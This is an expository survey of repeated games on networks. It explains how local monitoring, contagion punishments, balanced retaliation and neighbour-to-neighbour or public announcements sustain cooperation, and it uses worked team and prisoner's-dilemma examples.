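# Repeated games on networks: how communication between neighbours sustains cooperation

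## The model: players who see only their neighbours

A repeated game models people, firms or states that face the same choice together over and over. Game theorists use it to study how cooperation can last without a court or a contract to enforce it. A player who would gain by cheating today may hold back because the others can punish it tomorrow. In the textbook version, every player sees every past move, so everyone knows at once who cheated. In a repeated game on a network, each player is a node and sees only the moves of its neighbours, the players it is linked to.

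Nava's (2015) survey of the field, *Repeated Games and Networks*, gives several everyday examples of this model: shops with overlapping customers, relatives who lend to one another, and residents of a block of flats. Someone who sees a neighbour cheat may need help from people further away who did not see it. Players can freely pass messages through intermediaries, but nothing stops an intermediary from lying. Much of the theory is therefore about which networks let news of a defection reach everyone who must punish it despite this.

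### The stage game and the repeated game

The players play the same one-shot game, called the *stage game*, in every period. It has players numbered 1 to $n$, a finite set of actions for each player, and a payoff function $u_i$ for each player $i$, which gives that player's payoff for every combination of actions. In a team of four, for example, each member either works or shirks. A member who works produces 2 for everyone in the team, itself included, but loses 3 itself. If all work, each earns $4\times 2-3=5$. A lone shirker earns 6 and leaves the others with 3 each. If nobody works, everybody earns 0. A member always earns 1 more by shirking than by working, whatever the others do, so all four shirk in a single play, although each would earn more if all worked. This is a prisoner's dilemma with four players. Its only *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of actions in which no player can gain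 by changing its own action while the others keep theirs, is for everyone to shirk.

A list of payoffs, one for each player, is *feasible* if the players can reach it by playing some combination of actions, or by mixing several combinations in fixed proportions. The *minmax payoff* of player $i$ is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can:

$$\underline{v}_i=\min_{x_{-i}}\;\max_{x_i}\;u_i(x_i,x_{-i})$$

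Here $x_i$ is player $i$'s action and $x_{-i}$ the actions of all the others. Any of them may be random, but the others randomise independently of each other. With three or more players, punishers who secretly coordinated their random choices could sometimes push a player's payoff lower still, but the literature excludes this by convention. In the team game the minmax payoff is 0, since the other three can shirk and the best reply is to shirk as well. No equilibrium can give a player less than its minmax payoff, because the player could do better by playing a best reply to the others in every period. Authors usually rescale payoffs so that every minmax payoff is 0, and write $V^*$ for the set of feasible payoff lists in which everyone gets more than 0.

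In the repeated game a player cares about its *discounted average payoff*,

$$(1-\delta)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\delta^{t-1}u_i(a^t),$$

where $a^t$ is the combination of actions in period $t$ and $\delta$, the *discount factor*, is the weight between 0 and 1 that the player puts on the next period relative to this one. The factor $1-\delta$ in front only fixes the units, so that 5 in every period averages to 5. A $\delta$ near 1 describes patient players, or players who meet often.

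The network determines whose actions each player sees. In Benso's (2025) *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, players choose actions and send costless messages simultaneously in each period, and at the end of the period each player sees only its neighbours' actions. This is called *local monitoring*. A player's *private history* consists of its own past actions, its neighbours' past actions, and the messages it has sent and received. Its strategy is a rule that picks its next action and messages based on that history. Everyone knows the shape of the network, but no record of play is common to all players, so game theorists class local monitoring as a kind of *private monitoring*.

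### What works when everyone sees everything

The benchmark is the *folk theorem*: every payoff list in $V^*$ is an equilibrium payoff of the repeated game if the players are patient enough. The proof for Nash equilibrium is short. Everyone plays the combination of actions that yields the desired payoffs, and if player $j$ departs from it, the others hold $j$ to its minmax payoff forever. When $\delta$ is high, no one-off gain can outweigh that loss. But the punishment may also hurt the punishers, so once $j$ has cheated, they may no longer want to carry it out, in which case the threat is not credible.

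One remedy, due to Friedman, is to threaten only a return to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, since no further threat is needed to make players carry it out. In the team game that means shirking forever, which is as harsh as any punishment can be. In other games the stage-game equilibrium is milder than the minmax, and this threat then supports fewer payoffs. Another remedy is to punish the cheat for a limited time, to punish anyone who fails to punish, and so on. That works if players do not discount the future. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives a two-player example where it fails with discounting. The punisher loses 2 in each period of punishment, while the punished player gets 0. The punishment threatened against a punisher who stops must therefore be longer than the original one, and the next longer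 again. Since distant losses count for little, eventually no length of punishment is severe enough.

Fudenberg and Maskin replaced the ladder of threats with a reward. Fix a target payoff list $v$ in $V^*$. Pick a somewhat worse list $v'$, still above the minmax for everyone, and a small bonus $\varepsilon$. The strategy has three phases:

1. Play the combination that yields $v$. If a single player $j$ deviates, go to phase 2.
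2. Hold $j$ to its minmax payoff for a fixed number $T$ of periods, then go to phase 3.
3. From then on, play so that $j$ gets $v'_j$ and every other player $i$ gets $v'_i+\varepsilon$.

If a player $k$ deviates in phase 2 or 3, phase 2 starts again with $k$ as the target. Everyone ignores simultaneous deviations by two or more players, because an equilibrium only has to deter players from deviating alone.

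No player gains by deviating if players are patient enough. Let $\bar v_i$ be the most that player $i$ can earn in one period. A player who deviates in phase 1 gets at most $\bar v_i$ once, then 0 for $T$ periods, then $v'_i$ forever. If $T$ is large enough that $(1+T)\,v'_i>\bar v_i$, patient players lose by deviating, and the same reasoning covers phase 3. In phase 2, the player being punished gets at most 0 by resisting and prolongs its punishment. A punisher may have negative payoffs during phase 2, but its loss is finite, whereas refusing to punish would forfeit the bonus $\varepsilon$ in every period after the punishment ends. As $\delta$ approaches 1, the lost bonus outweighs any fixed loss.

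In the team game, with 5 each as the target and 4 each as $v'$, one period of punishment is enough. After punishing player 1, the team could reward players 2, 3 and 4 with an extra one half each by letting each of them rest one period in six while player 1 works in all of them. Player 1 then averages 4 and the others 4.5. The punishers do not need this reward here, since each of them would shirk anyway, but it illustrates how a reward consists of a different division of work that depends on who cheated.

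Such a division must exist, so the theorem has a condition for three or more players. Fudenberg and Maskin required $V^*$ to have *full dimension*, meaning as many dimensions as there are players, so that the players can raise or lower each one's payoff separately. In their counterexample, three players each get 1 if all choose the same of two options, and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other. Yet no credible equilibrium pays less than 1/4. In any combination of choices, random or not, some player faces two opponents who both lean the same way, and can get at least 1/4 at once by joining them. If $w$ is the worst equilibrium payoff, this deviation is worth at least $(1-\delta)\tfrac14+\delta w$, so $w\ge\tfrac14$. Because payoffs are identical, the others cannot punish a player who spoils a punishment without hurting themselves just as much,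 and they cannot reward themselves without rewarding that player too.

Full dimension is a stronger condition than the argument needs. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) showed in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* that it is enough that no two players have equivalent payoffs, meaning payoffs that become identical after changing the zero and the unit of measurement. Under that condition, there is a separate payoff list for each player such that each player likes their own list least. Phase 3 uses only this property. Fudenberg and Maskin needed no such condition with two players, because each can minmax the other at the same time and then return to the agreed path.

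Two details matter for networks. First, if a payoff list calls for mixing several combinations of actions, the players could follow a public coin toss, but *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1991) shows that patient players don't need one. They can follow a fixed timetable of actions that gives exactly the target payoffs, and whose remaining payoffs stay close to the target at every date, so that nobody is tempted to deviate partway through. Second, minmaxing may require punishers to randomise, and other players can't check whether they did so correctly. The 1991 strategy adjusts each punisher's later reward to exactly offset what it earned during the punishment, which leaves it indifferent among the actions it should be mixing. Everyone must then know what each punisher did. They see this directly when all moves are public,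 but on a network the information has to be passed on to players who didn't see the moves.

### One defection on a line

The four team members are arranged in a line, with links 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. Suppose for now that they cannot send messages or see their own payoffs during play. All have been working when player 1 shirks in period 1.

Player 2 sees the defection. Player 3 sees players 2 and 4 working, and player 4 sees player 3 working, so players 3 and 4 have the same private histories as if everyone had worked. Any strategy picks actions only from private histories, so players 3 and 4 must work in period 2, as they would have without the defection. If player 2 starts the punishment in period 2, it punishes alone, and player 1, shirking again, gets 4 from the two who still work instead of the intended 0.

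The problem is worse in period 3, because player 3 has seen player 2 shirk and can't tell why. Player 1 may have cheated and player 2 may be punishing it, in which case the one-period punishment is already over and player 1 should now do extra work for the team. Or player 2 may have just cheated, in which case player 3 should punish it in period 3. The two explanations require different actions and different rewards afterwards. Player 4, who learns only from what player 3 does, is a further period behind. The players are therefore not all in the same phase with the same target, as the three-phase strategy assumes.

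In the team game, shirking punishes everybody alike, so a crude solution is for each player to shirk forever once it sees a neighbour shirk. The punishment then spreads down the line one player at a time.

| Period | Player 1's payoff if everyone saw the defection | Who shirks on the line | Player 1's payoff on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 1, 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |
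| 4 onwards | 0 | all | 0 |

When players see everyone's actions, player 1 stays honest if $\delta$ is at least 1/6. On the line, where players see only their neighbours, $\delta$ must be at least about 0.34. Patient players meet this condition, so delay alone does not seem to rule out cooperation.

Messages would let the team do better. Player 2 could tell player 3 in period 2, and player 3 could tell player 4 in period 3, so all four could start punishing player 1 together in period 4. But players 3 and 4 would then be acting on player 2's unsupported word, since any information from player 1's end of the line must pass through player 2. The folk theorems for messages between neighbours depend on the network being *2-connected*, meaning that it stays connected if any one player is removed, and the line does not have this property.

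### Nash equilibrium and perfect Bayesian equilibrium

The spreading punishment can be a Nash equilibrium even when player 2 would rather not carry it out. If player 2 follows the rule and shirks from period 2, it earns 4, then 2, then 0 forever. If it says nothing and keeps working, players 3 and 4 never find out, so only player 1 shirks and player 2 earns $3\times 2-3=3$ in every period. At $\delta=0.9$ the discounted totals are 5.8 for punishing and 30 for staying silent. Player 2 prefers to stay silent whenever $\delta$ exceeds about 0.37. The threat therefore deters player 1 and is one player 2 would carry out only when $\delta$ is between 0.34 and 0.37, and it becomes less credible as players become more patient. Nava describes this as a general problem with permanent punishments, which can make cooperation so valuable that players continue it even after they see someone cheat.

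Strategies form a Nash equilibrium if no player gains by departing from its own strategy when the others follow theirs. The rule is a Nash equilibrium for all $\delta$ above 0.34, even though player 2 would not carry out the threat, because player 2 never has to do so if everybody works. *Sequential rationality* is a stronger condition that requires each strategy to be optimal after every history, including those that never occur when everybody follows the rule.

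When all moves are public, game theorists impose this demand through *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, which requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game after every public history. Fudenberg and Maskin proved their theorem for that concept. Under local monitoring there is no public history, and whether player 3 should punish player 2 depends on which of the two stories it believes. A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* (PBE) therefore specifies both strategies and, for every private history, a belief about the unseen past. The strategies must be optimal given the beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. *Sequential equilibrium*, used in some papers, is a stricter concept that also restricts beliefs after events of probability zero.

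Wolitzky (2013), in *Communication with Tokens in Repeated Games on Networks*, found no existing version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE) that suitably restricted what players on a network believe after an unexpected action. The paper illustrates the problem with three players on a line. If player 2 does something unexpected, player 1 may reasonably suspect that player 3 provoked it, so a rule that forbids player 1 to change its beliefs about player 3 is too strict. But if player 1 does something unexpected, player 2 learns nothing about player 3, because player 1 can affect player 3 only through player 2. Wolitzky's definition of PBE therefore requires player 2 to keep the same beliefs about player 3 in the second case.

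Laclau (2012), in *Local Communication in Repeated Games with Local Monitoring*, and later Benso avoided most of the difficulty by building strategies that do not depend on the details of what players believe. They consider histories with *unilateral deviations*, in which at most one player departs from its strategy in any period, though it may be a different player each time. After such a history, a player's prescribed play is optimal under any belief in which the others have also deviated at most one at a time. This condition is much weaker than requiring players to guess correctly what happened. The strategies must still handle more than in the Nash versions of these theorems, where the same player is the only deviator throughout, because here a different player may lie in every round of reporting.

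### Where the models differ

Results in this literature can seem contradictory because they concern different games. The games differ first in what players see. In Benso's model and in Laclau's 2012 manuscript, players see their neighbours' moves. In Laclau (2014), *Communication in repeated network games with imperfect monitoring*, each player sees only its own payoff. On the line, for example, when player 1 shirks, the payoff of each of the others falls from 5 to 3. From its payoff alone, player 3 would know that one of the other three players had shirked, but not which one. If players also saw their neighbours' moves, player 3 could deduce that it was player 1, and player 4 could narrow it down to players 1 and 2.

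Communication is *global* if players can send messages to everyone and *local* if they can send them only to neighbours. Ben-Porath and Kahneman (1996), in *Communication in repeated games with private monitoring*, combined local monitoring with announcements that everybody hears. A message may also be *public*, the same for all of the sender's recipients, or *private*, different for each. Laclau (2013), in *Repeated games with local monitoring and private communication*, kept communication global but made it private. In her 2012 manuscript, messages are local and public. Benso allows *subset* messages, which a player may send to any group of its neighbours, and the members of the group know they share the message. If player 2 on the line can send only public messages, it cannot tell player 3 about the defection without player 1 hearing. With private messages, it can tell player 3 one thing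 and player 1 another, and neither will know. A subset message to both assures each that the other heard the same thing. All these messages are *cheap talk*, meaning that they do not directly affect payoffs and are not binding.

Patience matters as well. A folk theorem concerns the limit in which $\delta$ goes to 1, or players who do not discount at all. In the limit a few lost periods have no effect on payoffs, so players can take as long as they like to spread the news. They may not even need messages. In Renault and Tomala's 1998 undiscounted model, players can spend a finite number of periods signalling to each other through their moves. At a fixed $\delta$ delay does have an effect, as the rise from 1/6 to 0.34 in the team game showed, and the question is how much cooperation a given network can support.

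Finally, payoffs may depend on everybody's actions, as in the team, or only on the actions of neighbours. In the second case, player 2 could hold player 1 to its minmax payoff without help, because it is player 1's only neighbour. But if player 2 must choose the same action towards all its neighbours, punishing player 1 also hurts player 3, who has done nothing wrong and may mistake the punishment for a defection.

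### When each link is its own game

That last complication disappears if players can treat each neighbour separately. Nava calls a stage game *separable* if each player chooses a separate action for each neighbour and receives the sum of the payoffs on its links, where the payoff on a link depends only on the two actions chosen for that link. Two traders who bargain over each deal individually are in such a game, but a shop that posts one price for all its customers is not.

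In a separable game, the two players on a link see everything relevant to that link, so monitoring there is perfect and the two-player folk theorem applies link by link. If one player cheats, the two minmax each other for a while and then resume cooperating. No other player needs to know, and the shape of the network is irrelevant. Wolitzky also assumes that every link has a Nash equilibrium that holds both partners to their minmax payoffs, as mutual defection does in a prisoner's dilemma. Partners can then punish on their own link without coordinating with anyone. He needs this assumption because players in his model see noisy signals, and an outsider may learn that something went wrong between two players without learning who was at fault.

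Nava calls the folk theorem trivial for separable games, which is right for payoffs that leave both partners better off than their minmax on every link, but not for every payoff in $V^*$. In a counterexample, three players are on a line, and a favour costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the receiver. Players 2 and 3 exchange favours in every period, and player 2 also does player 1 a favour that player 1 never returns. Their payoffs per period are 3, 1 and 2, all above the minmax payoff of 0. If everyone saw everything, player 3 could make player 2 keep helping player 1 by threatening to stop its own favours. On the line, player 2 can stop helping player 1 and keep exchanging favours with player 3, which raises its payoff from 1 to 2 per period at any discount factor. Player 3 never learns of this, and cheap talk does not help because player 1 can tell only player 2.

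## The prisoner's dilemma on a network, without and with messages

Most work on cooperation between neighbours who do not talk concerns players who, like the shop with one price for all its customers, cannot treat each neighbour separately. On every link of the network the two players face a prisoner's dilemma, but each player chooses a single action, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D), for all its links. Its payoff is the sum of what it earns on each link:

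| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | $1$ | $-l$ |
| Player defects | $1+g$ | $0$ |

The extra payoff from defecting on a cooperating neighbour is $g>0$, and the loss from cooperating with a defector is $l$. Authors assume $g-l<1$, so that two players who both cooperate earn more than two who take turns exploiting each other. The examples here use $g=l=1$, so a defector earns 2 from a cooperator, who loses 1.

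In the team of four, defections hurt players who could not see them. Here a player's payoff depends only on its neighbours' actions, so every player hurt by a defection sees it and can respond in the next period.

### Contagion

The simplest reply comes from Michihiro Kandori, in 1992, and Glenn Ellison, in 1994, who studied randomly matched players who do not know whom they are facing. In Ellison's model, which Min sets out in lecture slides on the paper, a random draw pairs an even number of players (at least four) anew in every period. Nobody can find a cheat again to punish it. But if players defect forever after meeting a defector, as the team did on the line, defection spreads from partner to partner, a process called *contagion*, and eventually comes back to the cheat.

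On a fixed network contagion works faster, since the cheat's neighbours stay the same and all of them reply at once. Nava and Piccione (2011), in *Efficiency in Repeated Two-Action Games with Local Monitoring*, worked out when the threat deters a cheat. A player who defects earns $1+g$ from each neighbour once and 0 from then on, whereas by cooperating it would earn 1 from each in every period. Cheating does not pay if

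$$1>(1-\delta)(1+g),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta>\frac{g}{1+g}.$$

With $g=1$, the players need a discount factor above 1/2 to sustain cooperation, on any network and with any number of neighbours. Defection also spreads to players further away, but this doesn't affect the cheat, who earns nothing from them.

### Why a player may refuse to punish

Contagion also has to be credible, which is difficult when a player must take the same action towards every neighbour. Suppose one of the five outer players in a star defects. If the centre follows the rule and defects, it earns 2 from each of the four cooperators and 0 from the defector, 8 in all. From the next period on, everyone defects and it earns nothing. If it ignores the defection and keeps cooperating, it earns 4 from the cooperators and loses 1 to the defector, which leaves 3 in every period. At $\delta=0.9$, ignoring the defection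 is worth 30 in total, against 8 for punishing it.

In general, suppose a player has $k$ neighbours who still cooperate and $m$ who defect, all equally important to it. Nava and Piccione's inequality implies that it prefers to punish only if

$$\delta<\frac{g}{1+g}+\frac{l}{1+g}\cdot\frac{m}{k}.$$

Here is what this means for one defecting neighbour with $g=l=1$:

| Neighbours still cooperating | Payoff from punishing (once) | Payoff per period from ignoring it | Player punishes if |
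|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | always |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | $\delta<0.75$ |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | $\delta<0.625$ |
| 9 | 18 | 8 | $\delta<0.556$ |

On a line, where nobody has more than two neighbours, contagion is credible at these payoffs however patient the players are. On the star it is credible only when $\delta$ lies between 0.5 and 0.625. Above that, a player on the rim can defect and expect the centre not to punish it. As in the team of four, patience makes the punishment less credible, and the effect is stronger for players with more relationships to lose.

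### Milder threats

Ellison faced the same problem in games where players meet at random, and solved it by making the threatened punishment less severe. As Nava explains, the punishment is just severe enough that a player whose partners all cooperate barely prefers to cooperate. Once one partner defects, cooperating is worth less, so the player prefers to defect.

The players can do this without outside help by splitting the game up. In the star at $\delta=0.9$, they can treat periods 1, 6, 11 and so on as one game, periods 2, 7, 12 and so on as another, and likewise for the rest, making five separate games. A defection in period 1 then leads to replies only in periods 6, 11, 16 and so on. Within each game the effective discount factor is $0.9^5\approx0.59$, which lies between 0.5 and 0.625, so the centre is willing to punish and nobody wants to cheat. Nava and Piccione showed that some such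 split exists for every sufficiently patient group on any network, and that the players do not need to know the network's shape.

The trick requires $l>0$, because otherwise no discount factor is suitable. All players must be equally patient, since they have to divide the game in the same way, and $g$ must be the same on every link. The trick also doesn't fix contagion's worst feature, that nobody ever goes back to cooperating. If a player on the rim defects once by accident in period 1, the whole star defects in every fifth period forever, and accidents in the other four games would end the remaining cooperation. Kandori had already pointed out that a little noise would cause contagion equilibria to break down.

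A public random draw removes that problem. Suppose that at the start of each period everybody sees the same draw, and with probability 1/3 it cancels all punishments and everyone cooperates again. Until the draw comes up, players behave as if their discount factor were $0.9\times\tfrac23=0.6$, so the centre of the star again prefers to punish. A mistake now interrupts cooperation for only a few periods on average. *Public randomization in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game with local interaction* (Cho, 2011) extends Ellison's idea to networks and constructs an equilibrium with public randomisation in which cooperation eventually resumes after any history, a property called *stability*. According to Nava, the construction works for every network.

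But players otherwise see only their neighbours, so a draw that everybody sees at the same moment is a strong assumption. It lets all players stop punishing on the same date.

### Punishments that end by themselves

Without a public draw, the natural fix is to punish for a fixed number of periods and then forgive, but neighbours may disagree about when the punishment ends. Suppose players 1, 2 and 3 are on a line and anyone who sees a defection defects for the next two periods. If player 1 defects in period 1, player 2 defects in periods 2 and 3, and player 1 expects player 2 to cooperate again in period 4. Player 3 did not see the original defection, so it may take player 2's defection in period 2 for a new offence. It would then expect player 2 to cooperate in period 3, and would take the defection in that period for another offence.

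Player 2 has only one action to meet both expectations. Nava notes that such disagreements can lead to endlessly repeated punishments, and that punishments of limited length need not form a sequential equilibrium on a general network.

Xue's *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Local Interaction* gets round this on lines by specifying what each player expects its neighbours to do next. A player who sees an unexpected defection assigns probability one to the simplest explanation. The equilibrium sustains cooperation among patient players and returns to full cooperation after finitely many periods, whatever has happened before. The line helps because a wave of defections travels outwards and stops at the ends.

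### Defections that travel round a cycle

On a network with a cycle, a wave of defections may come back. Suppose four players stand in a ring, each player answers an unprovoked defection with one defection of its own, and a neighbour who misses its reply is forgiven. Player 1 defects in period 1. Players 2 and 4 should both reply in period 2, but player 2 makes a mistake and cooperates. The wave then runs round the ring in one direction only, and nothing stops it:

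| Period | Who defects if players forgive a missed reply | Who defects under balanced retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 2, 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | nobody |
| 7 | 3 | nobody |

If player 2 had replied on time, two waves would have travelled around the ring in opposite directions, met at player 3 and stopped. Sending a second wave later in the opposite direction can therefore stop a one-way wave.

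The right-hand column follows a rule from *Efficiency in repeated games with local interaction and uncertain local monitoring* (Nava and Piccione, 2014). Each pair of neighbours keeps two numbers, $d_{ij}$ and $d_{ji}$, which record how many defections players $i$ and $j$, respectively, still have to make because of past play on their link. An unprovoked defection by $i$ adds one to $d_{ji}$. If $j$ then fails to defect, both numbers go up by one. A player defects whenever it still has a defection to make on at least one link, and cooperates otherwise. Both partners see everything that affects their two numbers, so they never disagree about them.

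We can see why this must end by counting defections. On every link, the difference $d_{ij}-d_{ji}$ equals the number of times $j$ has defected minus the number of times $i$ has. This follows from the rule, and it holds on all of a player's links at once because the player makes the same move on each. Once neighbours have worked off the defections they owe each other, a player therefore defects exactly when some neighbour has defected more often than it has. A player with the highest count cooperates while its neighbours catch up, then their neighbours catch up, and the group that has caught up only grows. When all the counts are equal, everybody cooperates. In the example, each of the four players ends with two defections.

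Nava and Piccione proved that this *balanced retaliation* is an equilibrium for players who care only about their undiscounted long-run average payoff. A player who earns $1+g$ by exploiting a neighbour must later receive $-l$ on the same link, and since $1+g-l<2$, it would have earned more from two periods of mutual cooperation. Repeated exploitation therefore cannot raise its average. The incentives are weak, though, because a single defection or refusal to punish does not lower the average, which finitely many periods cannot affect.

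The same argument applies to every network and after every history, so players need no particular beliefs about what they have not seen. An equilibrium is *belief-free* if each player's strategy remains optimal whatever the others have privately observed. Balanced retaliation has this property, and it also remains optimal whatever the shape of the network. *Cooperative networks with robust private monitoring* (Mihm and Toth, 2020) draws on the literature on belief-free equilibria.

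### Impatient players and convenient beliefs

Balanced retaliation fails if players discount the future at all. If a player on the rim of a large star defects for a long time while the centre keeps cooperating, the strategy requires the centre to defect for a long time in return, which would disrupt its cooperation with all its other neighbours. The longer the centre has to defect, the more patient it must be to go through with it, and no discount factor below 1 is high enough for every length.

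Nava and Piccione therefore cap the number of defections a player can owe on any link at two. When $l>0$, a neighbour responds to an offence with two defections. One would not be enough, because a player may owe a defection to one neighbour just when another is about to punish it. If punishments lasted one period, the player could gain by cooperating now, which gets the punishment over with, and defecting a period later. A second period of punishment for that new defection removes the gain.

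On a network without cycles, this is enough, because waves die out at the edges and full cooperation returns within $3n$ periods, where $n$ is the number of players. On a network with cycles, the limit breaks the balance between neighbours' counts, so a wave can circulate again. To choose its move, even a player whose own links are all at peace would then have to work out whether and when a wave will arrive from the other side.

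The solution is to give players beliefs under which they never expect a wave. A sequential equilibrium allows any beliefs that arise in the limit as mistakes become ever rarer, so Nava and Piccione choose the relative likelihood of different mistakes to produce the beliefs they need. On networks without cycles, a player defects by mistake in period $t$ with probability $\varepsilon^{\alpha^t}$, where $\alpha$ is a small positive number and $\varepsilon$ goes to 0. The player mistakenly fails to defect with the much smaller probability $\varepsilon^2$.

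If player 1 sees player 2 defect in period 2 on the line of three players with $\alpha=0.1$, there are two possible explanations. Either player 3 defected in period 1 and player 2 is replying, which has a probability of about $\varepsilon^{0.1}$, or player 2 has just made a mistake, which has a probability of about $\varepsilon^{0.01}$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the ratio of the second probability to the first grows without bound, so in the limit player 1 is certain that player 2 made a mistake and expects no more defections from that side.

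The 2014 paper's main result concerns players who know only who their own neighbours are. Mistakes by players with a single neighbour are now infinitely more likely than mistakes by players with several. A player who sees a neighbour defect therefore concludes that this neighbour has no other links, so no reply can travel round a cycle and return. This belief is possible because the paper assumes that players initially give every network positive probability. If players are patient enough, universal cooperation is a sequential equilibrium, and their strategies do not depend on those initial probabilities. Players may differ in patience and payoffs, as long as $l$ has the same sign on every link.

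Each player expects cooperation to return within two periods, but this belief may be quite wrong. On a ring, a wave of defection may keep circulating, and each time it returns, each player takes it for a new mistake by its neighbour. Nava and Piccione (2013), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games with Local Monitoring*, say that stability fails in this case, and leave for later work whether impatient players on general networks could ever achieve stability together with the other two properties. Players who know they are on a ring also cannot believe that their neighbour has no other links. For them, the split into separate games still sustains cooperation if $l>0$, but does not restore it after a mistake.

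### Letting neighbours talk

Much of this trouble arises because neighbours expect different things of a player, and a message could settle that directly. In *Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game with local interaction*, Cho (2014) lets players send messages only to their neighbours and constructs a stable equilibrium with cooperation on networks without cycles. Because messages are local, players must agree link by link. Cho points out that constructing such an equilibrium would not be difficult if players had a public random draw and could talk to everyone.

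The messages align neighbours' expectations. On the line of three, player 2 could tell player 3 in period 2 that it is replying to a defection and will keep defecting through period 3. Player 3 would then not mistake the second defection for a new offence, and players 1 and 3 would both expect player 2 to cooperate from period 4. Player 2 can lie, so an equilibrium must also give it an incentive to report truthfully when it will stop defecting.

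On networks without cycles, Nava and Piccione's players cooperate and recover from any mistake without messages, as Cho's players do with them. Messages let Cho's players learn from each other why a neighbour defected, which Nava and Piccione's players assume. Cho's result therefore relies less on convenient beliefs, but it requires a channel for messages and players who use it honestly. The equilibria without messages still exist when there is such a channel, because players can ignore what they hear.

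### From the prisoner's dilemma to other games

These equilibria depend heavily on the payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, as in the team game, a player can punish by defecting without needing a reward for it or knowing who defected first. Some of the constructions work under weaker assumptions. Nava and Piccione also allow a negative $l$, which makes the game resemble hawk–dove, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. Permanent mutual defection is then not credible, but their short punishments still work. All the constructions rely on having only two actions and payoffs that add up across links.

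They also aim at a single outcome, everyone always cooperating, whereas a folk theorem covers every payoff list in $V^*$. In a general game the right punishment depends on who cheated, but a distant player who sees a wave of defections learns only that somebody has cheated.

Players who do not discount can sustain more payoffs without messages or a public draw. Laohakunakorn (2022), in *A Nash Threats Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Local Monitoring*, proved that on any network they can sustain, in a sequential equilibrium, every payoff list that mixes combinations of actions in rational proportions and gives each player strictly more than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game. This is consistent with the example of the unreturned favours, because player 3 could not see how player 2 treated player 1 in that example but can here.

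*Nash threats*, like Friedman's, are threats to return to a stage-game equilibrium. They support fewer payoffs than minmax threats when that equilibrium is milder than the minmax. For example, let $g=\tfrac14$ and $l=-\tfrac12$ for two players on one link. Each player's minmax payoff is 1/2, because cooperating guarantees at least that much. The equilibria of the stage game pay 1/2 to one player and 5/4 to the other, or 5/6 to each if both randomise. A payoff of 0.6 for each is feasible and above the minmax, but no Nash threat supports it, because at least one player gets more than 0.6 in every equilibrium.

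With discounting, Laohakunakorn showed, even the Nash-threats version cannot hold in general, and a theorem must restrict either the payoffs or the network.

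## Announcements heard by everyone: how many observers each player needs

Laohakunakorn's players cannot talk. If players can address the whole group, the condition on the network depends only on how many neighbours each player has. In Ben-Porath and Kahneman's *Communication in repeated games with private monitoring*, players announce what they saw, and every payoff list in $V^*$ is a sequential equilibrium payoff for patient enough players if at least two others observe each player. The observers can be any distance from the players who must punish, because everybody hears them, but the difficulty is that an observer may lie.

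### Comparing two reports

The team of four shows why two observers are enough. Suppose the members stand in a ring and each sees the moves of its two neighbours. All make announcements simultaneously at the end of each period. If player 1 shirks and both its neighbours, players 2 and 4, announce it, everybody knows at once. The team can then punish player 1 as if all moves were public. Everyone shirks for one period, and from then on player 1 does extra work.

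Now suppose player 2 announces that player 1 worked, and player 4 announces that it shirked. Player 3 saw neither player 1's move nor any sign of who is lying, but it doesn't need to know. The team can make both authors of the conflicting reports pay, by giving players 2 and 4 the extra work from then on. A public random draw, which Ben-Porath and Kahneman's model allows according to Nava, can settle who rests in each period:

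| What has happened | Who may rest | Average payoffs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | 5 each |
| The team has punished player 1 | Players 2, 3 and 4, each with probability 1/6 | 4 for player 1, 4.5 for the others |
| Players 2 and 4 have contradicted each other | Players 1 and 3, each with probability 1/4 | 4 for players 2 and 4, 4.75 for the others |

If nobody has shirked, player 2 would lose by accusing player 1 falsely, because player 4 would contradict the accusation and player 2's payoff would fall from 5 to 4. If player 1 has shirked and player 2 tells the truth, player 2 gets 0 for one period and 4.5 in each period after that. If it denies the shirking, it gets 4 in every period from the next one on. Player 2 therefore tells the truth if $4.5\,\delta\ge 4$, or $\delta\ge 8/9$. The bonus of one half that punishers get in the three-phase strategy thus also rewards honest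 reporting. Player 1 would get away with shirking if player 2 lied, but it can't count on that, because lying would lower player 2's overall payoff.

A player already on 4 who causes another conflict stays on 4, so it gains nothing by lying. This is enough for the strategy to work, because the player also loses nothing by telling the truth.

### Lies during a punishment

The two 4s in the table have to be equal. If players who make conflicting reports got 4.33 instead, player 1, which gets 4 after its punishment, could contradict player 3 about something player 2 did. The conflict would then move player 1 to a phase with a higher payoff.

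Longer punishments create a similar temptation. One period is enough for the team, but suppose a game needs ten. After the first, player 1, who is being punished, falsely announces that player 2 failed to join in the punishment, and player 3, who also sees player 2, announces that it did. If the players went straight to the division of work for conflicting reports, player 1 would skip the remaining nine periods at 0 and still get 4 afterwards. So when the player being punished is one of the two in conflict, the ten periods should start again before the new division of work begins. Player 3 has no reason to provoke this, since it would end up with 4 instead of 4.5.

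In some games the punishers gain from the punishment. Suppose the players fine player 1 for ten periods and share the money. If player 3 misbehaves during that time, they should fine player 3 instead, so player 2 may prefer to stay silent and keep collecting from player 1. But player 4 also sees the misbehaviour and reports it, and the players treat player 2's silence as a claim that player 3 behaved. Player 2 then loses its bonus in every later period, whereas the fines from player 1 would have ended within ten periods, so a patient player 2 reports player 3.

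Announcements also help when punishers have to randomise. Every punisher has two observers as well, so everyone learns which moves it actually made, and the players can adjust its later reward as in Fudenberg and Maskin's 1991 strategy.

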